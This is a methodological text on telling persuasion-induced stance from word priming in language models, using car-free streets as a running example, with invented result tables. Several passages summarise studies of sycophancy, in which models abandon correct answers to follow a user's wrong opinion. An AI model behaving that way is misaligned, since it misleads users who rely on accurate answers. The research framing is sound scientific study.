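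A model can also miss the connection between the question and the dialogue. Modarressi and colleagues found that when the question and the text had no matching words, 11 models scored less than half as high on texts of 32,000 tokens as on short ones. GPT-4o fell less, from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. Those models are from early 2025 or before, and most persuasive dialogues are far shorter than 32,000 tokens. The fact the models had to find was also a single sentence in irrelevant text, whereas a persuasive dialogue returns to its subject in every turn. Missed connections are therefore probably a smaller problem in a stance test, but they would look exactly like a faded stance.

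The best way to address these difficulties is to ask several questions at increasing distances from the original proposition. Between the paraphrase and the grant, the researcher could ask, "Would you turn motorists away from the lanes around the cathedral on Saturdays?" This question applies the proposition to a single case without introducing a different policy. If the effect shrinks steadily with distance, the stance is probably narrow. If the effect appears with the original wording but not with the closest paraphrase, narrowness is a poor explanation, because the paraphrase asks about the same thing.

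The questions also need a *positive control*, a condition in which the researcher knows that the model has the stance. The simplest is an instruction at the start of a fresh conversation: "You believe that nobody should drive through an urban core." The instruction must also avoid the words of the test questions, or the control would confirm only that the questions can detect repeated wording.

Here is an invented set of results, showing the percentage of answers on the user's side:

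| Question | Neutral dialogue | Persuasive dialogue | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words, same proposition | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Lanes around the cathedral | 50% | 68% | 90% |
| Garage or pavements | 50% | 52% | 85% |

Answers to the grant question barely changed after persuasion, but they changed a lot when the model was instructed to hold the stance. The question can evidently detect the stance, so persuasion probably produced a narrower or weaker one than instruction did. If the instructed model, which was the positive control, had reached only 54 percent, the 52 percent after persuasion would not have shown whether persuasion had induced the stance, and the researcher would have needed to replace the question.

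An instruction is likely to have a stronger effect than an argument, so a question that passes this check could still miss a weak stance. There is some evidence that statements of this kind move answers to neutrally worded questions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put a short biography of the user before questions adapted from national election surveys. Describing the user as liberal or conservative shifted the answers in the matching direction in every model with enough usable data. However, the models were adapting to a user's politics and had not been instructed to hold a view themselves.

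Kodner and Gupta recommended something close to the grant question for their own field. Their "consequence-based" analysis gives the system a task that it could do well only if it had the ability in question. Unlike the grant question, a task that requires grammar has a correct answer. A model with no stance can choose wider pavements because they seem like good value, so this kind of evidence depends heavily on the neutral dialogue and the positive control.

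### Why one paraphrase is not enough

A single paraphrase can mislead as badly as the original question. The clearest example comes from a study that involved no persuasion. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) compared the political positions of five models in English, Spanish and French. They sent each of the 62 Political Compass statements separately, with no conversation history, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Each model chose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and completed the questionnaire four times in each language.

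On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 scored 2.125 points further to the right in Spanish than in English. The researchers then tried two other versions of the questionnaire. In the first, a translation program produced a new Spanish text from the original English. In the second, the program translated each language's version into German and back again, so that both the English and the Spanish changed. The table shows how far to the right (positive) or left (negative) each model was in Spanish compared with English:

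| Model | Official wording | New Spanish translation | Both languages reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.125 | +2.656 | −0.031 |
| GPT-4o | −0.062 | −0.625 | −1.906 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.094 | +0.250 | −1.031 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.000 | +0.594 | −1.469 |
| Mistral Large | −1.719 | −1.188 | −1.562 |

GPT-3.5's shift grew in the second version, which was a new translation, but disappeared in the third. A researcher who had stopped after the second version would have called the shift robust. Qwen-2.5 showed no shift with the official wording but a fairly large one after rewording. Rewording can create effects as well as remove false ones, so a researcher can't treat the reworded result as the correct one.

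The rewording was also mild. By the researchers' measure, the typical overlap with the original statement was still 0.63 in English and 0.57 in Spanish. Answers to individual statements mostly stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92 in English across the five models. But small changes added up when the researchers subtracted one total from another.

Some of the drop from +2.125 to −0.031 could be chance. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues recalculated the first figure with random selections of the same statements, 95 percent of the results fell between 0.219 and 4.469. They also collected the reworded answers in separate sessions, and caution against treating the differences as effects of wording alone.

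Unlike this comparison, a persistence test can use the same question after the persuasive and the neutral dialogue, so any constant effect of the wording cancels out. In the language study, the English and Spanish texts changed independently, so such effects did not cancel. A persistence test is still vulnerable if a particular wording happens to fit the dialogue well, for example because "keep motorists out" resembles something the user said, and only further paraphrases can reveal this.

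Huang, Padó and Weeber provide figures for estimating how many paraphrases to use. They rewrote policy statements without changing the meaning and had four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rate their agreement on a seven-point scale, 30 times for each version. One of their rewrites has the same frame as the slogan about car-free streets: "What the organizers of events should be able to request is a vaccination certificate." They then split the variation in the ratings into three sources. For the two Gemma-3 models, two ratings typically differed by this many points:

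| Source of the difference | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Different policy statement | 2.10 to 2.31 | 1.61 to 1.75 |
| Same statement, different construction | 0.63 to 1.23 | 0.53 to 0.92 |

The statement's content affected the rating most, but changing the grammar alone moved it by half a point to more than a point. Repeating the same prompt to Gemma-3-4B produced a difference of only 0.24 to 0.42, so random variation can't explain the effect of grammar.

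These typical differences equal √2 times the standard deviation for a single wording. A typical difference of 1 point therefore means a standard deviation of about 0.71. If the paraphrases vary independently, averaging over n of them divides this by √n:

- 1 paraphrase: 0.71
- 4 paraphrases: 0.35
- 9 paraphrases: 0.24

Most of the gain from using several paraphrases comes from the first few. Four or five for each level of distance seems a sensible minimum, with at least two different sentence frames among them, and the researcher should fix the set before collecting any results. Reporting the effect for every paraphrase is better than reporting only the average, because a shift that appears with only one wording is likely to be an effect of that wording.

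Not every study finds models this sensitive. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), models voted for or against parliamentary motions under several paraphrases of the voting prompt. Smaller models occasionally changed their vote, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini remained highly stable, even though GPT-3.5 is the model family whose economic shift disappeared in the language study. The votes may have been stable partly because a vote has only two outcomes, which hides any change too small to flip the answer.

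## Building control dialogues that change the words or the stance, one at a time

Even a lexically disjoint test question follows a dialogue full of "reclaim" and "livable", and both are about the same topic. To find out how much those words contribute, a researcher has to change the dialogue and ask the same question after each version. For the conversation about car-free streets, these are the main options:

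| Control | Case for the closure | Key words of the dialogue | Its sentence frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dialogue | absent | absent | absent |
| Turn-matched neutral dialogue | absent | absent | absent |
| Glossary or translation task | absent | present | absent |
| Shuffled words | mostly absent | present | absent |
| Same case in new words | present | absent | either |
| Same case in new frames | present | present | absent |
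| Opposite case in the same words | reversed | present | present |

### Dialogues that make no case

The simplest control is a chat that contains only the test question. It shows what the model would have answered without the persuasive dialogue, so it rules out a stance the model already had as the explanation for its answer. But this chat differs from the persuasive dialogue in length, topic and wording. In the dative experiments by Pucci and colleagues, comparing only with an empty context would have more than doubled the apparent size of frame priming.

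A turn-matched neutral dialogue with messages as long as the originals controls for length. For a ten-turn persuasive dialogue, it could be ten turns about growing herbs on a balcony. If the model gives in at the end of the persuasive dialogue, it should also give in on something in the neutral one, such as whether basil needs shade. Comparing the two then removes the effect that a long, agreeable conversation has on the model's answers, whatever the subject.

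A control dialogue that keeps the subject but leaves out the persuasion may not be neutral. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that conversations with language models shifted people's opinions even when the models had no instructions to persuade. An unrelated subject is safer, but only one of the two dialogues would then contain words about streets and cars.

Control dialogues can also differ in length from the dialogues they are compared with. In an experiment with human participants, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared three groups with a control group that had four-turn conversations on other topics. Two of the three groups also had four turns, but the largest, with 106 people, had between two and ten. The three groups add up to 162 of the 171 participants, which would leave only nine for the control.

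In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral control essay about the normal distribution, and then rate Putin. Average ratings, in standard deviations, were 1.04 after a favourable essay, −1.03 after a hostile one and almost exactly zero after the control. The act of writing an essay can't explain a gap that large, but praise and criticism of Putin could, since the control essay presumably contained neither.

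A researcher can use a glossary or translation task to expose the model to the key words of the persuasive dialogue without its argument. The user might ask for the Spanish for "livable" or the difference between "reclaim" and "recover", and keep asking such questions until each key word has occurred as often as in the persuasive dialogue. If this shifts the model's answers as much as the persuasion did, the words alone are enough to explain the shift.

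If it doesn't, the words may still have mattered in the original. Niu and colleagues found that meaning influences the strength of contextual entrainment, so a word in a list of definitions could have a weaker effect than the same word in an argument. Some definitions also favor one side. Defining "reclaim" as taking back what is rightfully yours, for example, already supports part of the user's case. Translating sentences such as "She wants to reclaim her evenings" avoids this problem and also removes the topic. Comparing a task that uses sentences about streets with one that uses sentences about evenings would give some idea of how much the topic adds.

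To remove a dialogue's stance but keep its vocabulary, the researcher has to shuffle the words within each sentence, because reordering whole sentences leaves every claim intact. Kodner and Gupta shuffled the words in the extra training sentences of their priming test, and the effect shrank but did not disappear.

A chat model may work out the original word order of the scrambled text. "Cars streets close cities to should" isn't hard to put back in order, and a model that does so has still read the argument. The researcher can check by asking the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which side the scrambled text supports. Garbled text may also affect a model in ways that ordinary text does not, so a small effect from scrambled text doesn't set an upper limit on the effect of priming.

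### The same case in new words

A paraphrase control keeps the user's claims and their order but replaces the vocabulary. "What a city needs is livable streets" might become "What a town lacks is pleasant roads." If the model moves just as far towards the user's side, the original words were not necessary for the shift. Related words and the shared topic remain, so this control can't remove every kind of priming.

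The best evidence from such a control comes from factual questions. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with a user even when the user is wrong. They gave three open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a user's wrong opinion.

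In the basic version, the user wrote "I believe the answer is (B)", and the researchers started the model's reply with "I believe the answer is (". This setup is ideal for induction heads, which could supply the "B" by copying. In another version, the user described the wrong answer without naming it, writing "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of "hydrogen".

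Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 7,428 of these descriptions, with a median length of ten words. A program checked whether each description shared any content words with the answer. If it did, the model rewrote the description, up to twice, and the researchers dropped the item if any overlap remained.

All three models followed the opinion more often when it described the answer than in the basic version, so the effect can't have required repeating the answer's letter or words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, eight of the ten most influential early attention heads were the same in both versions, and none of the ten qualified as an induction head. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether any were entrainment heads, but entrainment can't raise the score of a word that the opinion never used.

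The descriptions may have done more than reword the opinion, because a user who mentions what stars are made of seems to know some chemistry. This could explain why the descriptions worked better than a bare letter. The descriptions also contain words that people associate with the answer, so semantic priming remains possible. The model answered immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stance lasts.

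Other studies of sycophancy have reworded the pressure on the model without removing shared vocabulary. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that also process images, using three additional paraphrases of each type of pressure. On the log-odds scale, the types differed 2.1 times as much as paraphrases of the same type did. The two strongest types kept their ranks, but the order of the weaker ones was partly uncertain, which a single wording of each type would not have shown.

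*SyPS* (2026) ran a smaller check on requests for an independent opinion. In one set of questions, the original request lowered sycophancy by 0.196 and the paraphrases lowered it by 0.182. In another, the reductions were 0.042 and 0.029, so the paraphrases' effect was almost a third smaller. When a persuasive dialogue has only a small effect, its exact wording could account for much of that effect.

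A separate version of the dialogue changes only the sentence frames. The user keeps "city", "livable" and "streets" but says "No city can do without livable streets" instead of "What a city needs is livable streets." If the model's answers shift as much as before, structural priming and the copying of whole slogans are unlikely explanations, but repeated words could still explain the shift. This version can fail because a frame carries emphasis. "What a city needs is ..." presents livable streets as the thing that matters most, and a flatter sentence may persuade less.

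### For and against in two vocabularies

The same-words control is stronger when the other side uses those words too. In the crossed design, the researcher varies the side and the vocabulary independently, which gives four dialogues. Here is a sample sentence from each:

| | For the closure | Against the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary A | "What a livable city needs is streets closed to private cars, not streets open to them." | "What a livable city needs is streets open to private cars, not streets closed to them." |
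| Vocabulary B | "The old quarter thrives if the council bans personal vehicles and withers if it admits them." | "The old quarter thrives if the council admits personal vehicles and withers if it bans them." |

The two sentences in each row contain exactly the same words, while the two in each column argue for the same side with no content words in common. A good test question shares no content words with either row, such as "Is a mayor right to keep motorists out of downtown?"

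Suppose that each mention of a word adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a "yes", wherever it stands in the dialogue. The total effect of the wording is then

wording = Σ n(w) · c(w)

where n(w) is the number of times word w occurs and c(w) is what each mention adds. This is a *bag-of-words* account of priming, because it ignores the order of the words. The counts are identical on both sides of a row, so the two totals are equal and their difference is zero. The researcher doesn't need to know how strongly "livable" or "closed" affects the answer. Any difference that remains between the two sides must come from the arrangement of the words, and what a sentence claims depends on that arrangement.

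No published study of stance persistence appears to use this full crossed design. The proposal is based on priming research, in which Sinclair and colleagues compared two primes that used almost the same words in different syntactic frames. The crossed design also takes the difference between two conditions, but it varies the side argued instead of the frame.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) come close to a control that keeps the words the same and changes the stance. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, they gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models factual questions in which the user and another source each supported a different wrong answer, then swapped the two answers. When the models changed their answer, they more often followed whichever party the prompt presented as more trustworthy. Repetition alone can't explain this, because each party named both answers across the two prompts.

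In a related test, Shapira and colleagues changed only the percentage of earlier questions that a source had supposedly answered correctly, and the models followed the source more often as it rose. Current models evidently respond to what a text says about a claim as well as to the words in it. But these were again factual questions that the models answered immediately, and the test varied the source's reported accuracy rather than which side the claim supported.

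*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also independently varied whether a user's arithmetic was correct and whether praise was present. Crossing two factors is therefore practical in this field, though nobody seems to have crossed stance with vocabulary.

The four dialogues are harder to write than four sentences because swapping "open" and "closed" works for a slogan but not for every reason. "Closing streets to cars cuts exhaust fumes there" becomes false when reversed, which gives one side a worse argument. False statements can also cause stronger entrainment, so equal word counts wouldn't guarantee equal priming. It's better to choose reasons that could plausibly go either way, such as whether shops gain customers or whether the evenings feel safer.

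The model's replies can also introduce unintended differences between the dialogues. After an argument for closure, it might agree and repeat "livable", while after the opposite argument it might object and bring in "pedestrians". The researcher can avoid this by writing the replies in advance, in matching pairs, and inserting them as the model's turns.

There is some support for using scripted replies, although they may seem artificial. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the Putin experiment, varying both the side the essay took and whether GPT-4o wrote it or the user supplied it. The ratings followed the essay's side whoever provided it. They also did so when the researchers put the whole conversation into one message and labelled who had written what.

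The two teams disagree about what the original experiment showed. Lehr and colleagues found a larger effect when the prompt told GPT-4o that it could choose which essay to write. The gap between the favourable and hostile conditions was 4.18 standard deviations with the apparent choice and 3.23 without. They argued that text in the context would influence the model equally however the essay came about, so they took the difference as a sign of something like human cognitive consistency. Cummins and colleagues reply that the instruction to choose is itself text in the context. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject that criticism and cite new data.

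GPT-4o wrote a new essay each time, so the wording could differ between the conditions with and without a choice. Claude 3.5 rated 600 essays on four measures of quality and positivity, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result, but the ratings don't measure vocabulary. A control dialogue with the same essay after both instructions would have kept the essay's wording constant without any adjustment.

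### What matching words leaves in place

Even when two opposing dialogues share a vocabulary, a model can copy a whole clause from either. In vocabulary A, the dialogue for closure contains "What a livable city needs is streets closed", and the opposite dialogue contains "What a livable city needs is streets open". If the model starts its advice with "What a livable city needs is streets", induction heads will favour "closed" after the first dialogue and "open" after the second. This copying looks just like a stance, and word counts don't reveal it. A forced choice between newly worded options avoids the problem because the model has no such clause to continue.

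Negation causes two problems. People who argue against a proposal tend to say "don't" and "won't" more often, and the model may repeat these words. The sample sentences avoid this by using "not" once on each side or on neither. The second problem arises if a researcher creates the opposing dialogue by adding "not" to every claim, as in "Cities should not close their streets". This leaves "close their streets" intact, so the opposing dialogue could prime the policy it rejects. The two dialogues would then appear to differ less than they should.

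Words of approval and blame are the hardest to control for, because two dialogues can use them equally often but apply them to different things. "Thrives" appears once in each vocabulary B sentence, but in one it goes with banning vehicles and in the other with admitting them. A model might pick up only the link between "bans" and "thrives". Whether that link counts as a small part of a stance is partly a matter of definition. A question about a practical decision gives better evidence of a stance than one about whether the policy is good.

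Some expressions are so closely tied to one side that the other can hardly use them. An opponent of the closure can talk about "livable" streets, but a supporter would mention a "war on drivers" only to mock the phrase. Expressions like "war on drivers" should be left out of all four dialogues.

A standard list of positive and negative words will miss some loaded wording. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* treats "terribly effective" as strong praise and "perfectly adequate" as neutral, although the individual words suggest otherwise. A better check is to blank out the words that name the policy and show the rest to raters: "What a livable city needs is streets ___ to private cars, not streets ___ to them." If the raters can still guess which side the sentence came from, the remaining words are not balanced.

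The sample rows differ in both frame and vocabulary, so either could cause a difference in results between rows. Making the frame a third factor would separate their effects but would require eight dialogues instead of four. For most purposes, four dialogues and a separate change of frame should be enough.

### Checking a paraphrase before relying on it

A paraphrase can lose part of the argument along with the words. Before using one, the researcher should check five things:

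- **Persuasive strength.** Ask a disjoint test question straight after each version, before any distractor turns. The shifts should be about equal.
- **Claims.** List every claim in the original and have someone who doesn't know the purpose look for each in the paraphrase. Geng and colleagues used five persuasion techniques, including appeals to values and to empathy. Switching between those would change the argument, so it isn't paraphrasing.
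- **Length.** Match the messages turn by turn. A longer version contains more words that could act as primes.
- **Overlap.** Compare each paraphrase with the original, using the same overlap score and frame search as for a test question.
- **Source.** Use at least two models to write the paraphrases, neither of them the model under test. One model's favourite phrases could otherwise turn up in every version, and in the test questions too if it also wrote those.

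Human raters are useful for checking a message's claims but less reliable for judging how persuasive it will be to a model. Huang and colleagues had people check the quality of 900 persuasive messages and paraphrases covering 30 questions, but a well-written message can still affect a model differently than it affects people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that the gap between human and model reactions to an argument depended on how the argument was written and which strategy it used, but not on the type of claim. Researchers therefore need to measure persuasive strength on the model under test.

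A paraphrasing model that removes words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" would keep every claim in a message but might still weaken it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) analysed messages that Claude had written to persuade people, and found that such words statistically accounted for part of its advantage over human persuaders. The study did not measure their effect on a model.

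Showing that two versions are equally strong also takes more data than researchers might expect, because a small sample can show no significant difference even when the versions differ. If about 80 percent of answers favour the user's side after each version, 200 conversations per version give a 95 percent margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points on the difference. Reducing that margin to 3 points takes almost 1,400 conversations per version.

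An unnoticed difference in strength can look just like priming. Here is an invented example, with the percentage of answers on the user's side:

| Dialogue | Straight after | After eight distractor turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 50% |
| Original wording | 80% | 70% |
| Paraphrase | 62% | 58% |

The effect of the original wording fell from 30 points to 20, and the effect of the paraphrase fell from 12 to 8, so both kept two thirds of their initial effect. The paraphrase was much weaker from the start, possibly because it was a less persuasive argument. A researcher who looked only at the last column would miss this and might attribute the final 12-point gap to priming.

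Priming could also have helped the original straight after the dialogue, so the first column is inconclusive. If the glossary task, which uses the original vocabulary without any argument, moves the answers by only 2 points, that vocabulary is unlikely to explain an 18-point lead. The best remedy is to write a stronger paraphrase and repeat the test on new conversations. Choosing the version that happened to score 80 percent and reusing the same results would make a lucky paraphrase look as strong as the original.

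Conversely, a paraphrase that is more persuasive than the original can hide real priming, because the added persuasiveness offsets the priming lost by changing the words. The descriptions used by Chen and colleagues may have been more persuasive than the bare letter in this way.

### Deleting or summarising the dialogue

Deleting the persuasive dialogue before the test question removes the words the model could copy, but it also removes the stance, because whatever the model has taken from the argument exists only in the context.

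If the answers return to the starting point after full deletion, the researcher still can't tell whether the earlier shift was a stance or priming. If they don't return, something has probably leaked. The assistant may have a memory feature that saved the user's opinion, or a distractor reply may have repeated some of the dialogue's vocabulary. Full deletion is useful as a check for such leaks.

The researcher can also delete only the user's messages or only the model's replies. If the shift persists without the user's messages, the model's replies are enough to sustain it. This doesn't separate stance from wording, because the replies contain both, but it shows which text the researcher needs to paraphrase.

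A reworded summary keeps the position and replaces the words. After the dialogue, the researcher deletes it and inserts a sentence such as this one:

> Earlier, the user argued against letting people drive in urban centres, and the assistant came round to that opinion.

The summary shares no content words with either vocabulary in the crossed design, or with the question about motorists and downtown. If the model still supports the closure, it doesn't need the old vocabulary to keep its position. A person or another model has to write the summary, because the model under test would probably reuse its own phrases.

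The summary may have a stronger effect than the full dialogue because it states outright that the assistant changed its mind, which the dialogue might only have implied. A model could treat that statement almost as an instruction. The summary may also have a weaker effect on new decisions, because it leaves out the reasons. Comparing the two would mix these differences with the effect of the changed wording.

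A fairer comparison uses two summaries in which the same user makes the same argument about the same policy, and only the reported outcome differs. The first says the user persuaded the assistant, and the second ends with "and the assistant kept to the opposite opinion". If the model's answers change with the outcome, they depend on the position recorded for the assistant and not just on the topic. The researcher should write each summary from an actual conversation, including those in which the persuasion failed, so that the recorded position matches what happened.

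## Telling reused wording from a transferred attitude in the results

The crossed design gives a researcher four conversations about car-free streets, which argue for or against the closure in either vocabulary A or vocabulary B. More than one account can usually explain the model's later answers. If the effect shrinks when the test question changes, for example, researchers could attribute that to priming or to a narrow stance. Writing down what each account predicts before running the experiment keeps the researcher from choosing an explanation to suit the results.

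### Predictions to fix before the run

Priming depends on shared words and frames, so it can appear whichever side the user argued. A transferred stance varies with the side the user argued, persists when the wording changes, and also affects practical decisions.

| Comparison | If there is only priming | If the stance has transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Case for and case against, same vocabulary | Answers hardly differ | Answers follow the side argued |
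| Vocabulary A and vocabulary B, same side | Answers depend on which vocabulary the question shares | Answers hardly differ |
| Question in the dialogue's words and disjoint question | The effect disappears with the disjoint question | The effect survives, though it may shrink |
| Practical decision, such as garage or pavements | No consistent lean | Answers lean towards the side argued |
| Free text | Old words and frames return after either side | The position returns, with or without the old words |

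Real results will often match neither column, so the researcher should also decide in advance how to read the mixtures:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The position follows the side argued, and the old phrases return too | Both a stance and priming |
| The old phrases return, but the position does not | Priming without a lasting stance |
| Answers follow the side on a disjoint paraphrase but not on a practical decision | Persistence without transfer, or a practical question that can't detect the stance |
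| Answers follow the side only after vocabulary A | Copied clauses, or a better-argued dialogue in that vocabulary |
| Both sides push answers the same way | Exposure to the topic, or a habit of saying yes |
| Answers move away from the side argued | Resistance to the argument |

The plan should also name the main test question and the smallest effect that would matter. With four questions, several different numbers of distractor turns and a free-text task, at least one comparison will probably favour each account by chance.

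### Is a stance anything more than priming?

A sceptic could object that stance and priming are the same thing, and that any line between them is arbitrary. The model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so everything it takes from the dialogue is an effect of earlier text on later text.

The premise is correct. But the distinction doesn't need two kinds of influence. It concerns which changes to the context alter later behaviour. Let c(s, v) be a dialogue that argues side s in vocabulary v, and let x be the test question. The model's answer depends on

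P(yes | x, c(s, v))

The wording matters if changing v alters this probability while s stays the same, and the side matters if changing s alters it while v stays the same. Both effects are conditioning on context, and the same parts of the model might be responsible for both, but they imply different later behavior. A user who argued for the closure and then asks about delivery routes in different words will get slanted advice if the side matters, but probably not if only the wording does.

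Changing a text's vocabulary can slightly change what it claims, which is a reason to check the paraphrases carefully. The same problem affects any experiment that tries to vary wording and meaning separately.

The side argued can also affect later answers for reasons other than a stance on streets, such as deference to the user. In all four dialogues, the user holds the position the dialogue defends, so a model that only defers to the user would produce the same pattern as one that had adopted the position. The researcher could add a version in which the user ends with "I was only playing devil's advocate, and I actually think the opposite." Simple deference would be a poor explanation if later answers still followed the arguments and a good one if they followed the user's declared opinion, although the admission would also give the model a reason to discount the arguments.

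General tone is another confound. A case for the closure may be cheerful, describing children playing and pavement cafés, while the case against it describes bankrupt shops. A model that reads the cheerful case could then become more positive about everything. Questions to which a supporter would answer no, and questions on unrelated subjects, can detect some of this. A stronger check is to write a gloomy case for the closure, about exhaust fumes and road deaths, and a cheerful case against it.

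### Two effects from four numbers

Write for/A for the percentage of answers that support the closure after the case for it in vocabulary A, and name the other three rates in the same way. The *stance effect* is the difference between for and against, averaged over the vocabularies:

stance effect = ½ [(for/A − against/A) + (for/B − against/B)]

The *wording effect* is the difference between A and B, averaged over the sides:

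wording effect = ½ [(for/A − for/B) + (against/A − against/B)]

In this invented set of results, the overlapping question is "Does a livable city need streets closed to private cars?", which shares its content words with vocabulary A. The disjoint question is "Is a mayor right to keep motorists out of downtown?"

| Question | for/A | for/B | against/A | against/B | Stance effect | Wording effect |
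|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 78% | 66% | 46% | 34% | 32 points | 12 points |
| Disjoint | 58% | 57% | 47% | 46% | 11 points | 1 point |

For the overlapping question, the stance effect is the average of 78 − 46 and 66 − 34, which is 32 points. The wording effect is the average of 78 − 66 and 46 − 34, which is 12 points. Vocabulary A made the model 12 points more likely to support the closure even when the user had used it to argue against the closure.

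An experiment without the crossing could have badly misestimated the stance effect. If the supporter had used vocabulary A and the opponent vocabulary B, the comparison would have been 78 against 34, a difference of 44 points that adds the wording effect to the stance effect. With the vocabularies swapped, it would have been 66 against 46, a difference of 20 points, because the wording effect would have been subtracted from the stance effect.

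The stance effect compares persuasion in opposite directions, so it is usually larger than the shift from a neutral dialogue to a persuasive one and isn't directly comparable to a before-and-after result. The wording effect measures only the difference between vocabularies A and B, so it would be zero if both made "yes" 10 points more likely. Researchers would need a neutral dialogue to detect that shared increase.

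With 200 independent conversations per cell, the standard error of either effect is

SE = ½ √[Σ p(1 − p) / 200]

where the sum runs over the four rates, written as proportions. For rates near 50 percent this is about 3.5 points, which makes the 95 percent margin of error about 7 points. The disjoint question's stance effect therefore lies between roughly 4 and 18 points. That excludes zero, so these invented results would be evidence of a persistent stance, although a fairly weak one. The wording effect of 12 on the overlapping question also excludes zero.

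### Why the missing 21 points may not be priming

The stance effect is 32 points on the overlapping question and 11 points on the disjoint one. The four rates don't support attributing the 21-point difference to priming and the remaining 11 points to stance.

The overlapping question shares its content words with vocabulary A but has none in common with vocabulary B. If exact repetition had inflated the stance effect, the effect should have been larger after the A dialogues. It was 32 points after both the A dialogues (78 − 46) and the B dialogues (66 − 34).

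That comparison is less precise than the main effects. The difference between the two vocabularies' stance effects, called the *interaction*, has a margin of error of about 13 points, so these data couldn't exclude a moderate contribution from repetition. If the stance effects had been 43 points in A and 21 in B, the average would still have been 32, but the effect would have been 22 points larger where the question shared the dialogue's wording. The model might then have been copying a clause such as "streets closed", or dialogue A might have argued better. A question written in B's words would help to tell these apart, since copying should then favour B, while a better argument should still favour A.

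The disjoint question may also be less sensitive to the model's attitude. "Is a mayor right to" brings in the powers of mayors, and a model could support car-free streets but think that the council should decide. A positive control can measure this difference in sensitivity. Suppose that instructions to favour the closure and instructions to oppose it produce answers 80 points apart on the overlapping question but only 28 points apart on the disjoint one. The dialogue's 32-point effect on the overlapping question would be 40 percent of the possible gap, and its 11-point effect on the disjoint question would be 39 percent. On these invented figures, the difference in sensitivity would account for almost all of the 21-point difference between the two effects.

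Chance is a weaker explanation for the 21-point difference. If the two questions were asked in separate sets of conversations, the margin of error on that difference would be about 9 points. If each question was asked in a copy of the same conversations, the researcher should calculate the difference within each conversation, because the two answers are related.

### Scoring what the model writes

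A line of advice for a mayor needs more interpretation than a yes-or-no answer. A reader may recognise the dialogue's slogans in it and assume that the model has also kept the dialogue's position.

The raters should therefore see only the output, without knowing which dialogue came before it, what the experiment is about or which result the researcher expects. Model judges should also see only the output, because the dialogue's words can influence their ratings if they are in the context. The rating scale needs separate options for a balanced position and for no position, because a reply that lists reasons on both sides differs from one that doesn't address the issue.

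At least two raters should score a sample independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Pucci and colleagues labelled sentence frames by hand, kappa was between 0.71 and 0.92, depending on the model that had written the sentences. Grammar has clearer rules than opinion, but they still needed a written policy for sentences such as "The business promised the mayor it would comply", which looks like a double-object sentence but doesn't describe a transfer. Stance raters need the same kind of policy for answers like "Close the streets, but only on Sundays."

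*Masking* reduces the influence of familiar phrases. Before the raters see an output, a program replaces every phrase from the dialogue with a blank. The advice about parking from the first example then reads:

> ____ is a ____ centre, and the quickest way to ____ it is cheap parking that brings drivers back.

A rater can still see that the writer wants more cars. If the model had written only "What a city needs is livable streets", almost every word would be blanked out, and the rater should record no position, because a motorist could say the same.

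The masking program needs to use the same list of phrases, drawn from all four dialogues, for every output, because separate lists could leave patterns of blanks that reveal which dialogue an output came from. Masking can also delete the model's position, for instance if every word of "close the streets to private cars" is on the list. It is safer to give the masked outputs to one group of raters and the originals to another. If the stance effect appears only in the originals, either the raters were reacting to the reused phrases or masking removed the position, and someone has to read the outputs to find out which.

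The results table should have a separate column for word overlap next to the stance rating. For each of the four dialogues, the researcher can report the percentage of outputs that support the closure and the share of the outputs' content words that come from vocabulary A and from vocabulary B. If support varies with the side taken in the dialogue while overlap varies with its vocabulary, the table shows both a stance and priming.

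Counting shared single words can't distinguish a model that repeats a slogan from one that merely uses the same common words. Pucci and colleagues also calculated BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on matching sequences of words. Before scoring each completion, they removed the sentence beginning they had supplied, so that the score covered only words the model had generated. In Phi-2, completions that matched a coherent prime's frame averaged 10.09, compared with 5.05 for those that didn't.

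### Why adjusting for overlap can bias the estimate

Controlling for overlap by comparing only outputs that repeat the dialogue's words to the same degree can give the wrong answer, because persuasion affects the overlap too. A model that supports the closure is more likely to write "livable" than one that opposes it.

Suppose that the wording has no influence on the model's position at all. The case for the closure produces 60 percent support and the case against it produces 40 percent, both in vocabulary A. After either dialogue, 75 percent of the supporting outputs contain "livable", and so do 25 percent of the others. With 200 invented outputs per dialogue, the counts of support are:

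| | Outputs with "livable" | Outputs without it | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the case for | 90 of 110 (82%) | 30 of 90 (33%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| After the case against | 60 of 90 (67%) | 20 of 110 (18%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Difference | 15 points | 15 points | 20 points |

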